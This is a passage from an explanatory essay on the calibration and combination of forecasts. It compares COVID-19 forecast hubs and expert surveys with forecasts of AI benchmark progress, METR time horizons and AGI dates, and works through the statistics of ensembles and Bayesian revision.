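Judging the forecasts only on the weeks of a surge would be unfair, because a forecaster who always predicts disaster would look best. Reich and colleagues therefore looked for repeated failure over consecutive weeks and in separate waves. Their informal rule was to publish a type of forecast only if coverage of its 95% intervals never stayed below 50% for more than three weeks in a row. In September 2021 they cut the Hub's official case forecasts from four weeks ahead to one, and hospitalisation forecasts to 14 days.

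The CDC stopped posting COVID-19 case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, posted as Omicron spread, the outcomes for most locations fell outside the 95% intervals at every horizon from one to four weeks. One model, LNQ-ens1, had done better than the Hub's ensemble on most measures, with coverage of at least 90% at all geographic scales. But its last forecasts were submitted in June 2021, before Delta and Omicron, so nobody knows whether it would have forecast those waves better.

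### The experts' own ranges

Those teams had models and months of data. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to forecast the size of the pandemic at the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). Each person gave an estimate and a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

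| Outcome by 31 December 2020 | Experts' median | Public's median | Later figure | Experts whose range contained it | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 10 | 50 | 4.55 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

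The experts were much more accurate than the public, but their 75% ranges were far too narrow. Some members of the public had trouble with the instructions. Among the quarter of the public who scored best on a numeracy test, coverage was somewhat higher, at 10% to 27%.

Only the count of deaths is a direct observation. Recchia and colleagues took the fatality rates from estimates that Imperial College published in October 2020, and divided UK deaths by the UK rate to get infections. An error in the UK rate would therefore change the answers to two questions. The experts were also volunteers recruited on social media. They included 65 statisticians but only 19 epidemiologists, so the results may not apply to the scientists who advised the government.

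Deaths also depended on what the government and the public did after April, so an expert who was thinking only of the first wave could have forecast that wave correctly and still missed the total.

### The AI forecasts that have resolved

People who forecast AI progress have few past results to learn from. In mid-2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, predicted two benchmark scores for June 2022. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, they expected the best score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, to rise from 44% to 57%, but it reached 68%. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, they expected a best score of about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

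A year later Steinhardt made his own forecasts for July 2023. The outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, much better than in 2021. But two outcomes near the middle of one person's ranges are weak evidence of calibration, since ranges that are far too wide would produce the same result.

In a larger test, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* grades a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The table gives the latest starting values the survey supplied.

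| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
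| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The last column averages 77%, close to the ideal 80% and far better than the British experts managed in 2020. This average makes the group look somewhat better than it was. Only about four in ten respondents gave usable intervals, and they may have thought harder than the rest. Most respondents were recruited through the organisers' newsletter and social media posts, and expected fast AI progress. Some also answered after OpenAI announced results for its o3 model, which had already settled part of the question. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, so the coverage for that row may be based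 on the older figure.

The median forecast for public concern was too high by a factor of 3.2. The median forecast for revenue was too low by a factor of 1.9, partly because the starting value was four months old. Epoch AI considers revenue the most striking miss, though the miss on public concern was larger on a log scale. Repeating the starting value would have beaten the group on public concern and done only slightly worse on SWE-bench, missing by 9 points instead of 7.

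The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of its models' risks. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category.

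Forecasters without a special interest in fast progress have tended to guess too low. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public, asked how well AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

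AI reached the experts' 2030 forecast within weeks, so they certainly got the question wrong. It is less clear how badly they misjudged AI's ability, because the benchmark is small and its problems change every quarter. According to a reader's comment under the post, the hard set had 15 problems, so 14% is about two correct answers and 33% is five. If we treat the problems as a random sample, five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 58%.

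In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours. The superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours and the public's was 3, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. From the starting value of 1.5 hours, with about eight months to go, doubling every seven months would give 3.3 hours and doubling every four months would give six. The experts therefore in effect extended METR's older, slower trend.

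Claude Mythos Preview already had an 80% horizon of roughly four hours that spring, about the forecast level, and Naam's indirect estimates for newer models are higher. The forecasts therefore look too low, but the year isn't over, and METR's change of test suite in November could affect which number is used to score them.

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the scenario's own publisher, the AI Futures Project, estimates that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, nine months of progress in the scenario would take about fourteen months. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* acknowledges that two of the scenario's authors also did worst on RE-Bench in the 2025 survey, where they expected too much.

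The 65% figure depends on several choices. The publishers graded themselves, and they graded a scenario, which may differ from their median forecast. One measure, coding uplift, had no reliable starting value because they wrote the scenario before METR's first uplift study appeared. Their estimate for early 2025 was therefore too high, and the AI Futures Project thinks this may make the grade too harsh. Even benchmark scores can be disputed. *AI 2027* had coding agents reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, and *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% that September. The organisers of the 2025 survey, however, resolved the same benchmark at 80.9% for the end of the year, probably because they accepted different test conditions.

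Forecasts about AI have erred in both directions, so an analyst can't correct them by assuming that forecasters underestimate AI. The superforecasters of 2021 and the institute's experts underestimated progress, while *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. The 2025 respondents were close on several benchmarks but underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern.

### Many forecasts, few surprises

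The 2025 survey has hundreds of forecasters, but the table includes only seven of its outcomes, and five of those are benchmark scores. Epoch AI notes that scores on its benchmarks are quite correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying ability. If AI in general improves faster than expected, forecasts for programming, mathematics and cybersecurity are all likely to be too low.

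Suppose, as an extreme case, that an analyst makes ten forecasts a year with 80% intervals, and that they all depend on the general pace of AI. All ten intervals contain the outcome if the pace falls within the range she expects, and all ten miss if it doesn't. If she is perfectly calibrated, she gets ten out of ten in four years out of five, on average, and zero in the other. An overconfident analyst whose range is right only half the time gets ten out of ten every other year, on average. One perfect year therefore favours good calibration over this degree of overconfidence by only 0.8 to 0.5, or 1.6 to 1. Ten independent successes would favour it by 1.6¹⁰, or about 110 to 1.

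Real forecasts are only partly correlated. If the correlation between any two successes is ρ, then n forecasts provide about as much information on coverage as this many independent ones:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Twenty forecasts with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent forecasts. Adding more forecasts with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 2.

The same problem affects the COVID-19 studies. Reich and colleagues stress that outcomes across the states are highly correlated within a week, and the 9.7 million case forecasts cover only a handful of national waves. Recchia's respondents gave thousands of ranges, but for only four related outcomes in a single year. These studies can show that forecasters failed to anticipate those events and can compare groups who faced the same questions, but they provide much less information about how often similar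 failures will occur.

One good year doesn't show that an individual is calibrated either. Cotra came third among the 421 people in the 2025 survey, yet she soon thought her January 2026 time-horizon forecast was too low.

### Correcting the next forecast

An analyst can collect more evidence by asking questions that resolve within a few months and choosing outcomes that don't all depend on benchmark progress. She might forecast release dates, revenue, new laws and data-centre construction as well as test scores. She would need about 30 independent outcomes to tell 80% coverage from 60% with reasonable confidence, and more if they are correlated. A good record over three months would not guarantee good forecasts over ten years, as the fall in the Hub's coverage between one-week and four-week forecasts shows.

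She can also widen her intervals in proportion to her past misses. For each old forecast, she divides the distance between the median and the outcome by the distance from the median to the end of the 80% interval on that side. For a growing quantity, she measures both in doublings. A ratio above 1 means that the outcome fell outside. Suppose her last ten ratios, in order of size, are:

0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0, 3.1

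Only half her intervals contained the outcome. To reach 80%, she would multiply the width of her next interval by the ninth ratio, 2.0. The eighth ratio would have covered eight of these ten outcomes, but using the ninth allows for the small sample. If she next forecasts a time horizon of 100 hours, with an interval of 50 to 200 hours (one doubling each way), the corrected interval is 25 to 400 hours (two doublings each way).

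This correction works only if future misses resemble past ones. Ten misses from the same year of rapid change may mostly reflect one surprise. Reich and colleagues were starting to test corrections based on the ensemble's past errors, and they warned that the resulting intervals might be too wide to inform decisions. The analyst should therefore check that the correction improves her WIS as well as her coverage.

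If most outcomes fell on the same side of her medians, she should also move the medians, though not all the way after a single surprise. The median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% too low before o3's results appeared, and forecasts made afterwards were about 10% too high. Epoch AI's reviewer had considered even 75% a reasonable forecast, and now thinks he gave o3's jump too much weight.

The analyst should also compare her score with that of a simple baseline. The Hub's flat line is a fair test for an epidemic, which can rise or fall. A flat line is too easy to beat for a time horizon that has risen for years, so the baseline should instead extend the trend and base the width of its forecast range on past deviations from that trend. She has to choose the fitting window in advance, because that choice can determine whether her forecast beats the baseline. Starting from Claude Opus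 4.5, METR's January trend lines since 2019, 2023 and 2024 give horizons of 22, 45 and 124 hours for the end of 2026. If the outcome is 40 hours, Cotra's median of 24 hours will have been 0.7 doublings too low. That would beat the 2019 line, which would be 0.9 doublings too low, and the 2024 line, which would be 1.6 too high, but not the 2023 line, which would be less than 0.2 too high.

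## Measuring disagreement and combining forecasts

METR's three trend lines differ more than fivefold on the time horizon at the end of 2026, and nobody can score them until METR publishes the outcome. Until then, the analyst can measure how far defensible methods disagree. She should treat that spread as a minimum for model uncertainty, because methods that agree may share a mistake. She can then combine the forecasts into an ensemble, which usually does better than picking one of them.

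### One result, many defensible answers

An analyst can start with a single model and vary each choice that another competent person might have made differently. METR did this for its own time horizons in March 2026, just after removing the mistaken penalty on steep curves. It focused mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest AI model, whose 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes by the standard method.

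Solving METR's logistic curve for the task length gives the horizon at any success rate p, where h is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness:

Horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so β is about 0.6. The curve is very flat, with a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task and a 37% chance on a 30-hour one. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours to check it against.

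The curve is flat partly because the model failed a few very easy tasks. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable, and a failure greatly lowers that probability if the curve puts success near 100%. A few such failures therefore flatten the whole curve, which lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon, as the mistaken penalty did. To show the effect, METR refitted the curve as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the results were now strictly better, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

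METR then tried about ten other ways to relate success to task length. One gave every model the same slope. Another capped the chance of success at 99.5%, since people also fail trivial tasks now and then. Others used no formula and averaged the results of tasks of similar length. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimated task lengths differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. METR also tested how well each method predicted results on families of tasks it had left out of the fit. The curve with a common slope did best, and several others, including the standard one, were close behind.

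| Change to the method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for every model | About 8 h 20 min |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10–15% lower, as for other recent models |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjustment for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

The second figure doesn't appear in METR's note, but it follows from the percentages there.

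Only 34 of the suite's 228 tasks are public, meaning that anyone can read their text and solutions online. If a model's horizon drops sharply when these tasks are left out, the model may have learned the answers in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised solutions. Most of the drop for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from four machine-learning research tasks. It succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts at each of them, while Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half. So a handful of tasks can add nearly five hours to a horizon. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 10%.

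The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore likely to include many whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Capping the lengths at eight hours is a crude correction. Another METR correction adds more random noise to the task lengths, refits the curve many times and measures how much the horizon rises. Adding as much noise as the data already contain multiplies the horizon by about 1.56 on average, so METR divides by 1.56 to estimate the horizon without noise. In single runs, though, the added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon, so METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

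The adjustment makes little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. If it is right, it lowers only the newest points on the chart and makes the recent trend less steep.

METR still considers the choice of tasks more important than any of these. Its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from about 5 to 66 hours, comes from redrawing the task families, tasks and attempts at random. It is 3.7 doublings wide, or more than 13 months of progress at 110 days per doubling. The lowest figure METR reports for any combination of choices, 5 hours 9 minutes, is only 1.2 doublings below the standard figure, or about four and a half months. Even the wide interval covers only tasks like those METR already had, so it can't show how the model would do on work that calls for judgment.

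### CovidSim's 940 inputs

Researchers outside Imperial College later did a similar analysis of CovidSim, the simulation behind Report 9. The code takes 940 input parameters, many of which play no part in simulating COVID-19. With advice from Imperial's team, the researchers tested 60 of them and kept the 19 that most affected the results. They then ran the code 3,000 times for each of two policy scenarios, varying all 19 within plausible ranges.

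The code amplified the uncertainty in its inputs. The relative spread (standard deviation divided by mean) of deaths was about three times the average relative spread of the inputs in one scenario and twice in the other. Just three inputs caused between half and two-thirds of the variance: how long people are infected before they become infectious, how soon the sick isolate, and how far distancing reduces contacts. In the first scenario, Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths. The average over all the runs was nearly twice that number, and a few unlikely outcomes were five or six times that number.

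Unlike METR, these researchers could compare their spread with a real outcome. Britain's recorded deaths were well above the first scenario's range. The second scenario, with a higher reproduction number and later restrictions, came closer but still fitted poorly. The simulated epidemic took off too late in both. Both scenarios assumed rules that Britain didn't follow, so the mismatch doesn't refute Report 9. But the range produced by varying 19 inputs didn't allow for a wrong starting date, a wrong policy or a missing mechanism. A forecaster needs other people's models to capture some of that uncertainty.

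### Twenty-eight models of American deaths

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored the death forecasts that teams sent to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The evaluation covered 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021, and included the 28 models that had submitted complete forecasts in at least 60% of those weeks. Each forecast gave 23 percentiles for weekly deaths, one to four weeks ahead. Each model's score was its weighted interval score (WIS) relative to that of the Hub's flat baseline, adjusted for the difficulty of the forecasts it had submitted.

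| Model | Relative WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 47% | 86% |
| IHME's later model | 0.79 | 25% | 59% |
| Flat baseline | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 46% | 87% |

The ensemble's error was 39% lower than the baseline's, and no model beat it overall. Two models came close, so most of the ensemble's advantage was that nobody had to identify those two in advance. Ten of the 28 models, counting the baseline itself, did no better than the baseline.

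The ensemble did best overall because it was consistent. It made the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half for more than three-quarters of its forecasts and the only one to beat the baseline in every location. It did less well when forecasts mattered most. In early December 2020, its worst week for forecasts four weeks ahead, 15 of 26 other models beat it. Its 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes in some of the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, including those in North Dakota and Florida. As with case forecasts, most models were too low as a wave rose and too high as it fell, and averaging can't remove an error that the models share.

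The arithmetic explains both the success and the limit. For any set of forecasts:

(Error of the average)² = average squared error − average squared distance from the average forecast

Suppose one model forecasts 600 deaths, another forecasts 900, and 800 people die. The squared errors are 40,000 and 10,000, which average 25,000. Each forecast is 150 from their average of 750, and 150² is 22,500. The difference is 2,500, which is the squared error of the average forecast, since 750 is off by 50. The squared error of the average forecast can therefore never exceed the average squared error of the models. It can exceed that of the best model, and averaging gains nothing if all the models make the same forecast.

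### How many models, and which ones

If k models have equally large errors, with variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two, the error variance of their average is:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models instead of using one cuts the typical error by 21%. Going from four to ten cuts it by another 6%, and adding any number of further models would cut it by at most 5% more.

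Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, found much the same pattern in real forecasts. They used forecasts of cases and deaths in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France, made from March 2021 to March 2022, and built ensembles of every size from the models available in each country. Performance improved most between two and four models. Beyond four, it levelled off or improved slowly, but it depended less and less on which models were chosen. With few exceptions, ensembles of four or more models beat a flat baseline.

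Ensembles that combined disease-transmission models with purely statistical ones did about as well as those that used a single type. This is surprising because, by the identity above, disagreement among equally accurate models lowers the ensemble's error. One likely reason is that models with different equations were still fitted to the same case counts and missed the same turning points. The samples of single-type ensembles were also small. The pool contained no near-duplicate models, so the results can't show that including them is harmless.

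### Mean or median

The Forecast Hub first took the mean of all the models' forecasts at each percentile, then switched to the median in July 2020. Suppose five models forecast 900, 1,000, 1,050, 1,100 and 6,000 deaths, the last because of a programming error. The mean is 2,010 and the median is 1,050. The median would be the same if the fifth model had forecast 1,200, so it also ignores how far a single outlying forecast is from the others, even if that forecast is right. The choice matters less when no forecast is extreme. Becker and colleagues got very similar results with both.

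Forecasters also have to decide what to average, and this matters more when models disagree strongly. Suppose that one statistician's 80% interval for hospital admissions is 600 to 800 and another's is 1,400 to 1,600. Averaging the percentiles at each end, as the Hub did at first, gives 1,000 to 1,200, a narrow range that neither statistician believes in. Averaging the probabilities treats the two forecasts as equally likely to be right. If both are bell-shaped, the combined 80% interval runs from about 630 to 1,570, with almost no chance of an outcome near 1,100. Averaging percentiles works well when the models differ mostly by chance errors. When the models reflect rival theories, averaging probabilities preserves the disagreement, so a ministry can see that it needs a plan for either case.

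### Why learned weights often fail

Becker and colleagues also built ensembles from only the three, five, eight or ten models with the best scores over the previous four weeks, and some of these ensembles gave the better models extra weight. None consistently beat the plain median of all the models, and for deaths they more often did worse. Forecasts of Polish cases were the clearest exception, and nothing about the models chosen there explains why.

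Economists have for decades called this pattern the *forecast combination puzzle*. Estimation error in the weights explains much of it. Suppose two models have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero. The ideal weights are inversely proportional to the models' error variances, but the forecaster has to estimate those variances, in this case from four past weeks. The table shows the combined forecast's error variance as a multiple of the better model's.

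| Weights | Two equally good models | Second model has twice the error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Learned from four weeks | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Ideal | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Even when one model is much better, the weights learned from four weeks of scores do worse than equal weights. Ideal weights would improve on equal weights by only 11%, and the noise in the scores more than cancels that gain. If the models are equally good, there is about a one in five chance that one of them gets more than 80% of the weight by luck.

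With a longer record, the learned weights would perform better in the second column, provided the models' relative skill stayed the same. Relative skill often changes during an epidemic, because a model that did well in a quiet month may do badly in a surge. Becker and colleagues cite an American study in which trained weights improved forecasts of deaths but not of cases. Cramer and colleagues report that more complex ensembles were modestly more accurate but also more erratic. Dropping a plainly broken model is different because it doesn't require a precise estimate of skill.

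An AI analyst has even less data. One year of resolved questions, most of them about benchmarks, isn't enough to justify weighting forecasters differently. She would do better to collect four to six serious forecasts of the same quantity and take the median, as Becker and colleagues also advise for epidemics.

### What people add to models

For *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues asked researchers and volunteers to forecast weekly cases and deaths from October 2020 to March 2021. Participants entered a median and a width for each forecast on a web page, and the team averaged their answers. The team then compared this crowd forecast with two models of its own and with the median of the other models submitted to the German and Polish Forecast Hub, of which there were about five on average.

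| Forecast two weeks ahead | WIS for cases | WIS for deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Median of other models | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Model that extends the current reproduction number | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Model that derives deaths from reported cases | – | 1.22 |

The crowd predicted cases better than the models did, but was worse at predicting deaths. In November 2020 every method overshot when German cases stopped rising, but the crowd adjusted fastest. Its members may have known that a partial lockdown had started and that testing rules had changed, which a model couldn't infer from past case counts. Deaths depend mostly on cases already reported, and models handle the delay between the two better than intuition does.

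The crowd was also far too confident. In its forecasts of cases, the 90% intervals contained 55% of outcomes two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. The evidence is thin because only 32 people took part, most stopped after one week, and a typical forecast combined predictions from just six people. The only two who forecast every week were among the study's authors.

Adding the crowd and the reproduction-number model to the other models cut the error in two-week-ahead case forecasts by 10% and left the error in death forecasts about the same. For deaths, the ensemble would have gained most from the model based on reported cases, although that model alone did worse than the ensemble. A weak model can still help if it errs in a different direction from the rest. The benefit mostly disappeared when the ensemble used a mean instead of a median. Bosse and colleagues suggest that the model was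 often right about the direction but wrong about the distance, and distance has little effect on a median.

Economists had to add judgement in a different way in 2020, by changing the models themselves. Ho (2021), in *Forecasting in the Absence of Precedent*, reviews four attempts for the United States. Most of the models were versions of one equation:

Xₜ = BXₜ₋₁ + Cεₜ

Here Xₜ is a list of economic variables, such as output and unemployment, in period t. The shocks εₜ are random, C sets the size of their effects, and B sets how slowly those effects fade. The estimates of B and C came from decades of data that included no pandemic.

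| Adjustment | What stayed as before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allow much larger shocks | How slowly shocks fade | Wider intervals that fitted the outcomes better; central forecasts hardly changed |
| Add a new kind of shock for COVID-19 | How slowly shocks fade | In April 2020, 95% intervals left out the fast rebound in jobs and spending |
| Use monthly data to estimate the current quarter | How monthly and quarterly figures move together | Output: forecast 12% below its level at the end of 2019, actual 10%. Investment: forecast 22% below, actual 9% |
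| Carry over the forecast errors of the 2007–09 recession | The shape of a recession | Output forecast to fall at annual rates of about 10% and then 5%; it fell 33% and then rose 38% |

All four assumed to some extent that the slump would behave like earlier ones, but it turned out to be deeper and much shorter. Ho argues that forecasters could have foreseen part of this, because many of the layoffs were temporary and people were already discussing a quick recovery. He recommends that forecasters express such a judgement as a probability. They can assume that B is probably close to its old value, perhaps lower, and revise that estimate as new data arrive, instead of fixing B at the old value or replacing it with a guess. He also wants forecasters to state their assumptions plainly, so that a reader who disagrees with one can tell which way the forecast is wrong.

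An AI analyst faces the same choice after an unusually strong model comes out. If she treats it as a large shock, she widens her interval and leaves the growth rate unchanged. If she treats it as a change in the process, she also moves the centre of her forecast. She can give each reading a probability and average the resulting forecasts, as with the two statisticians.

### Forecasts of AGI that forecast different things

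Long-range AI forecasts seem well suited to being combined in an ensemble. Some of the best known come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers; the Forecasting Research Institute's panel; and Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast public questions.

| Source | What has to happen | Condition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
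| The same survey | Every occupation can be fully automated | The same | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| The same, superforecasters | The same | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes a fixed set of tests | None | August 2028 |
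| The same | General AI passes a harder set, including robotics | None | October 2032 |

The average of these dates is 2053, but the dates are forecasts of two different events. The average is too late for the easier event and too early for the harder one, and adding more forecasts doesn't correct this.

Metaculus needs narrow definitions so that its questions have clear answers. Sarma and colleagues point out that narrower targets are easier to reach, which makes the platform's dates earlier than those of surveys. They also separate three stages that forecasts often mix up: a capability first exists in a laboratory, companies then deploy it widely, and the economy changes measurably. In American manufacturing, electricity took two to four decades to affect productivity measurably after factories began to use it. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no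 major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

Much of the 69-year gap inside the AI Impacts survey is probably a *framing effect* rather than a difference between stages. In a framing effect, people give different answers to nearly the same question because of how it is worded. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the need for economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues also use "high-level machine intelligence" in two senses, for machines that outperform people at every task and for machines that do most professions as well as a typical person.

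Forecast dates that depend on different conditions need to be put on a common basis before they are compared. The institute's experts gave a median 80% chance that AGI would arrive by 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Multiplying 80% by one half gives about a 40% chance by 2050, so the unconditional median is later than 2050. This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people. The AI Futures Project's much earlier dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down.

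The forecasts were also made in different years. The AI Impacts median moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the Metaculus date moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Comparing researchers' answers from 2023 with a Metaculus forecast from July 2026 may therefore overstate how much the two groups now disagree.

Forecasters still disagree when they answer identical questions. In a 2025 survey by the institute, a quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30% or less. In an earlier tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed widely about the dangers of AI after months of structured debate. An ensemble is useful for combining such forecasts because they all concern the same event.

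### When forecasters share their evidence

Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction platforms and computing-power models have all moved towards earlier dates. They regard this agreement across independent methods as a stronger signal, but the methods are only partly independent. Surveyed researchers, Metaculus forecasters and modellers of computing trends all see the same model releases and benchmark charts. They also read one another's work, and Metaculus forecasters can see the community's median. If the charts overstate progress in real work, the dates from all three methods will be too early.

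Suppose each forecaster's date has two independent errors, one shared by everybody and one of their own, each with a standard deviation of three years. Ten forecasts will have a standard deviation of about three years, because the shared error moves them all equally and adds nothing to the spread. An analyst who assumes independence will divide that by √10 and conclude that the average is accurate to within about one year. Its typical error is actually √(9 + 0.9), or 3.1 years, because averaging reduces only the forecasters' own errors. With a hundred forecasters it is still 3.0 years.

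Shared evidence also changes how to combine probabilities. Suppose two forecasters each began at even odds on whether AI will complete the client's month-long project by a given date, and each now says 70%. If one relied on a benchmark and the other on an unrelated trial inside a company, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the combined odds are 49 to 9, or 84%. If both relied on the same METR chart, the combined probability is still 70%.

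Before combining forecasts, the analyst can list the main inputs behind each one. She can first combine the forecasts that depend on the same data, then combine the groups, so that five forecasts from METR's trend don't get five times the weight of one from company records. She can also change a shared input and see how the forecasts move. If five forecasts extend METR's horizon at 110 days per doubling and that horizon is twice the true value, all five dates are 110 days too early, and correcting the error wouldn't change how closely they agree.

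## Revising a forecast and acting on it

Even a good ensemble goes out of date when METR publishes a new time horizon or the ministry gets another week of death counts. Bayes' rule determines how much to revise the forecast when there are two competing hypotheses. The forecaster multiplies the current odds of the first hypothesis against the second by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the new observation is under the first than under the second.

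### One noisy reading

Suppose the best AI model has a time horizon of 40 hours, and that horizons double every seven months on a slow trend or every three and a half months on a fast one. Seven months later, the horizon would be 80 hours on the slow trend and 160 hours on the fast one. METR then measures 160 hours.

If the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ doublings, the likelihood ratio in favour of the fast trend is:

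exp{[(y − m_slow)² − (y − m_fast)²] / 2σ²}

Here y is the reading and each m is a prediction, all in doublings. With y = 2, m_slow = 1 and m_fast = 2, this equals exp(1/(2σ²)).

| Standard deviation of the error | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the fast trend, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 doublings | 7.4 | 88% | 65% |
| 1 doubling | 1.6 | 62% | 29% |

An analyst who starts at even odds expects 1.5 doublings over the next seven months. The precise reading raises her estimate to 1.9, but the noisy one raises it only to 1.6. Doubling the error divides the exponent by four, so she would need four independent noisy readings to learn as much as from one precise one. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from about 5 to 66 hours, corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.95 doublings, so the bottom row is the realistic one. Testing four models on the same tasks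 wouldn't provide four independent readings, because a fault in the tasks would affect them all.

A result that both hypotheses predict should hardly change the forecast, however impressive it looks. METR (2025) asked AI experts and superforecasters in advance how particular results would change their views. Both groups said that AI beating people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would tell them little, since many already expected that by 2027. If AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the median expert would put the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress at 20.5%, and the median superforecaster at 18%. Forecasters can later use such answers to check whether a large change in their forecast matches what they had planned.

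### The AI Futures forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasters publish the reasons for their revisions, so readers can compare each revision with the one the arithmetic supports. They first moved their median date for full coding automation later by roughly three to five years, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes to improvements in their model since they published *AI 2027*. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took the change as proof that AGI was never coming in 2027 and that American policy rested on a fantasy. Within a year, the forecasters had moved back toward earlier dates.

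| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead | Assumption about slowdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – | Unclear |
| 2 April | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – | Unclear |
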